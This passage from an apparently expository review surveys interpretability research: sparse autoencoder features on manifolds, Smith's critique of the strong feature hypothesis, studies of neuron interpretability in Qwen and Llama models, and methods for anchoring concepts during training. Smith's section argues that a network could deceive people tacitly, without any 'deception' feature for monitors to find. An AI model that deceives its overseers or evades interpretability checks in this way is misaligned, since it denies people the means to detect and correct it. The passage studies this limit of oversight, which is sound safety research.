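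The Llama experiments used SAEs of five designs, keeping only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each concept, features were added one at a time, each chosen to explain as much of the remaining variance as possible. The total variance explained levelled off only after many more features had been added than the concept's manifold had dimensions, so the SAEs had diluted these concepts across many features. For the concept of calendar years, most SAEs had some features that followed the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that followed the decade.

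The reconstructions still preserved the shapes, so the main difficulty is finding out which features belong together. Features that cover different parts of a circle can point in different directions and may never be active at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i b_is_i\right).$$

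Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if not, $b_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together or exclude each other. A and B would have a positive $J_{ij}$, while the separate Monday and Tuesday features would have a negative one. A large value of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same group.

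In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, the $J_{ij}$ values separated the three groups clearly, but similarity between the features' directions did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had specified in advance, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to a mixture of things blur the groups.

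Manifolds may also explain some of the earlier negative results for SAEs. Two training runs may cut the same circle into different sections, which would make dictionaries unstable. Adding a large multiple of Wednesday's direction also moves the activation off the circle, which could make steering unreliable. Both explanations are plausible for concepts such as days and years, but they don't explain why a feature would activate on both "coffins" and "coffeeshop".

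### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers hope to describe a network's whole computation by listing enough of its features. This hope depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which is that every variable in the computation is a direction, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. Lewis Smith criticises this hypothesis in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

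One of Smith's objections is that there may be no fixed set of simple concepts to list. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds. Features could keep splitting until an SAE has one for every training example, and such a list would explain nothing. A network may also need variables that match nothing in its input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter makes sense only to someone who knows the program.

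A list of features also leaves out how the network computes each one. For example, a feature for Arabic text might depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar.

Smith's most important objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it knew something although no part of it represents that knowledge. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero chooses one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the positions that followed were better on average. Some variable may record the choice, but perhaps only the whole search represents the reason for it. If a network could pursue a goal or deceive people in this way, researchers looking for a "deception" feature might find none even though the network was deceptive. Smith accepts that many concepts do have directions, so lists of features can still reveal examples of worrying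 behaviour, but they can't rule it out.

The best reply is that features need not be single directions, as long as they add together. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability research, linearity matters much more than whether each feature has one dimension. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt with little change. The days of the week fit this view as long as the vector for the day adds to the vectors for the rest of the sentence, and researchers would then list planes as well as directions.

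A defender could also add the connections between features to the list. AlphaZero's search consists of many explicit evaluations of positions, and its choice of move follows from how it combines them. With both changes, the hypothesis can accommodate circles, counters and the Arabic feature. But the defender then concedes much of Smith's case, because people can no longer understand each entry on its own. The extended list might also describe a deceptive computation perfectly without containing an entry for deception.

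However, Smith shows that tacit representation is possible, but not that language models rely on it for anything important. AlphaZero runs its search with a separate program, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. A reader of Smith's essay wondered whether someone could build a toy network that represents something only tacitly. Researchers could then test their methods on a known case.

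The same reader doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a network without linear features from one whose linear features people cannot understand. Smith replied that the strong hypothesis seems to predict that sufficiently large and well-tuned SAEs would converge on one set of features, but knew of no evidence for this at the time, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues later found that most, but not all, of the directions in their smaller SAEs persisted in the larger ones, which partly fits the prediction.

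Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete description of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved towards work with nearer-term safety benefits, such as monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour. Urgent needs prompted this change more than any finding that a complete description is impossible.

### New evidence on neurons

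One reason to look beyond single components is the belief that neurons are hard to interpret, which Cammarata disputes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He splits each neuron in Qwen3-32B into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and examines them separately. Preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

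The audits tested whether the contexts that activate a neuron have something in common, so the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audits can also make a neuron's activations seem less related than they are. The auditing tool used only the text before each activation, so it missed that some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". Cammarata regards the percentage as a rough guide and says it also depends on what counts as one thing.

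One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one function expanding to cover related cases. But if a researcher had fixed the concept as "iy" in advance, the neuron's response to "do it yourself" would count as a false positive.

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars raises the same issue. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Pictures that contain V shapes but no cats or cars would test this. If the neuron stayed inactive on them, "V shape" would be another name for "cat or car".

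The 90% figure therefore mainly concerns coactivation, and chiefly precision. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, also tests functional role. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later components use it. Most neurons had a single role, or one role with far more causal influence than the others.

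They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with SAE features, a test against random text gives little information about recall. In another test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablation. This is strong evidence because it tests both conditions together. The description has to predict when the neuron is active, and the predicted activations have to work in place of the real ones. The test covers only strong activations, but these are also the ones that affect the model most.

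The result on weak activations came from one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction may therefore involve more neurons as models grow, even if every neuron is easy to describe.

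*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what neurons contribute to the output. Each MLP neuron, when active, adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpret these vectors with the J-lens, a linear map for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. The map is an average, over many positions in a text, of Jacobians, which describe how small changes in an activation affect later values (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

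In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John. The neuron has poor precision for either subject, but it has the same effect on the output for both.

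Shone and Dunlap tested the functional role of neurons by switching them off and by moving their outputs to other layers. The results are not evidence that a neuron is active whenever a concept is present. A neuron could also contribute one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, and so never contribute both at once.

Their results also support the view that facts are spread across many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. A single neuron can therefore have a clear role even when recalling the fact depends on a group of neurons.

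In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used both kinds of evidence, selecting neurons for what activates them and for what they contribute. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

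Other researchers remain sceptical of Cammarata's broader claims. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Even if Hilton is right, most neurons could still have one main function, because knowing what each neuron does is only a small part of knowing how millions of them work together.

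### Training a concept into a chosen place

Instead of searching a finished network for a concept, developers could try to fix its location during training. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026) describes a method for this called Sparse Concept Anchoring. It adds two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\mathcal L_{\text{structure}}+\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}.$$

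The structure term spreads the activation vectors out, and the network scales each to length 1. The concept term pulls labelled examples of a concept towards a chosen direction, such as $r=(1,0,0,0)$, while unlabelled examples can end up anywhere.

The researchers tested the method on a small autoencoder that compresses colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstructs them. They anchored red with about 83 labelled examples, or 0.09% of the training samples, and deliberately made some of the labels wrong. To suppress red, they removed the part of each activation that lay along $r$:

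$$h'=h-(h\cdot r)\,r.$$

The error in reconstructing red rose from 0 to about 0.28, compared with 0.25 if red came out as medium grey. Lime and purple, which lay at right angles to red, were unaffected. The length of the removed part equals the cosine similarity to red, so the error should grow with the square of that similarity. A colour with a similarity of 0.5 should have a quarter of red's error. The measured errors followed this pattern closely ($R^2=0.99$), and orange was damaged less than red.

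Anyone with a copy of the network could undo suppression, so the researchers also tried to delete red permanently by setting the weights for its dimension to zero. This also damaged cyan, and $R^2$ fell to 0.37, because the network had used the same dimension for other colours. In a second version with five dimensions, they pushed all examples away from the red dimension early in training and let red occupy it later. Deleting the dimension then raised the error for red to about 0.34, close to the one third expected if red came out as a random colour. This did not measurably damage cyan, and $R^2$ was 0.98.

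The target, location and budget were fixed before the test, which removes the problem of finding a good match by luck. The experiment also shows that placing a concept in a chosen dimension does not keep other concepts out of it. Attraction alone put red in the right dimension, but other colours had to be kept out for deletion to affect red specifically.

The method has not been tried on a transformer, where information about a concept could bypass the anchored dimension through the residual stream, or attention could bring it back from other tokens. Red is also much easier to label than deception. The researchers think the method could cope with noisy labels for whole passages, and that reserving extra dimensions could help with concepts of unknown shape, but they have tested neither idea on a language model. They don't know how many concepts one could anchor before performance suffered.

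Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, propose building localisation into the hardware as well. They start from additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each input variable and add up the results:

$$y=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n).$$

In a model without interactions between variables, one can read off what each variable contributes. Interactions make this harder, because 20 variables already form 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups. Decision trees are also easy to follow, because each branch tests one variable. On small tables of data, both kinds of model can perform about as well as neural networks.

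Seet and colleagues argue by analogy that hardware could encourage the same kind of simplicity. Graphics processors exchange large amounts of data quickly, which favours densely connected networks. If communication between units were slower and more limited, each unit would have to do more by itself, and designers could penalise complex interactions. Their closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who penalised connections between neurons during training. The networks became more modular and easier to interpret and performed only slightly worse, but the tasks were small.

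The analogy fits concepts poorly because the variables in a table already have names, such as age or income, whereas a language model has to form its own concepts from text. Giving each unit more to do could also move the complexity inside the units instead of removing it. Seet and colleagues accept that biological brains, their main example of a localised architecture, are hard to interpret, but point out that doctors can change a patient's behaviour by stimulating particular regions. They give reasons to expect that localised hardware would make networks easier to control, but they do not show that such a network would represent a concept like deception in one place.
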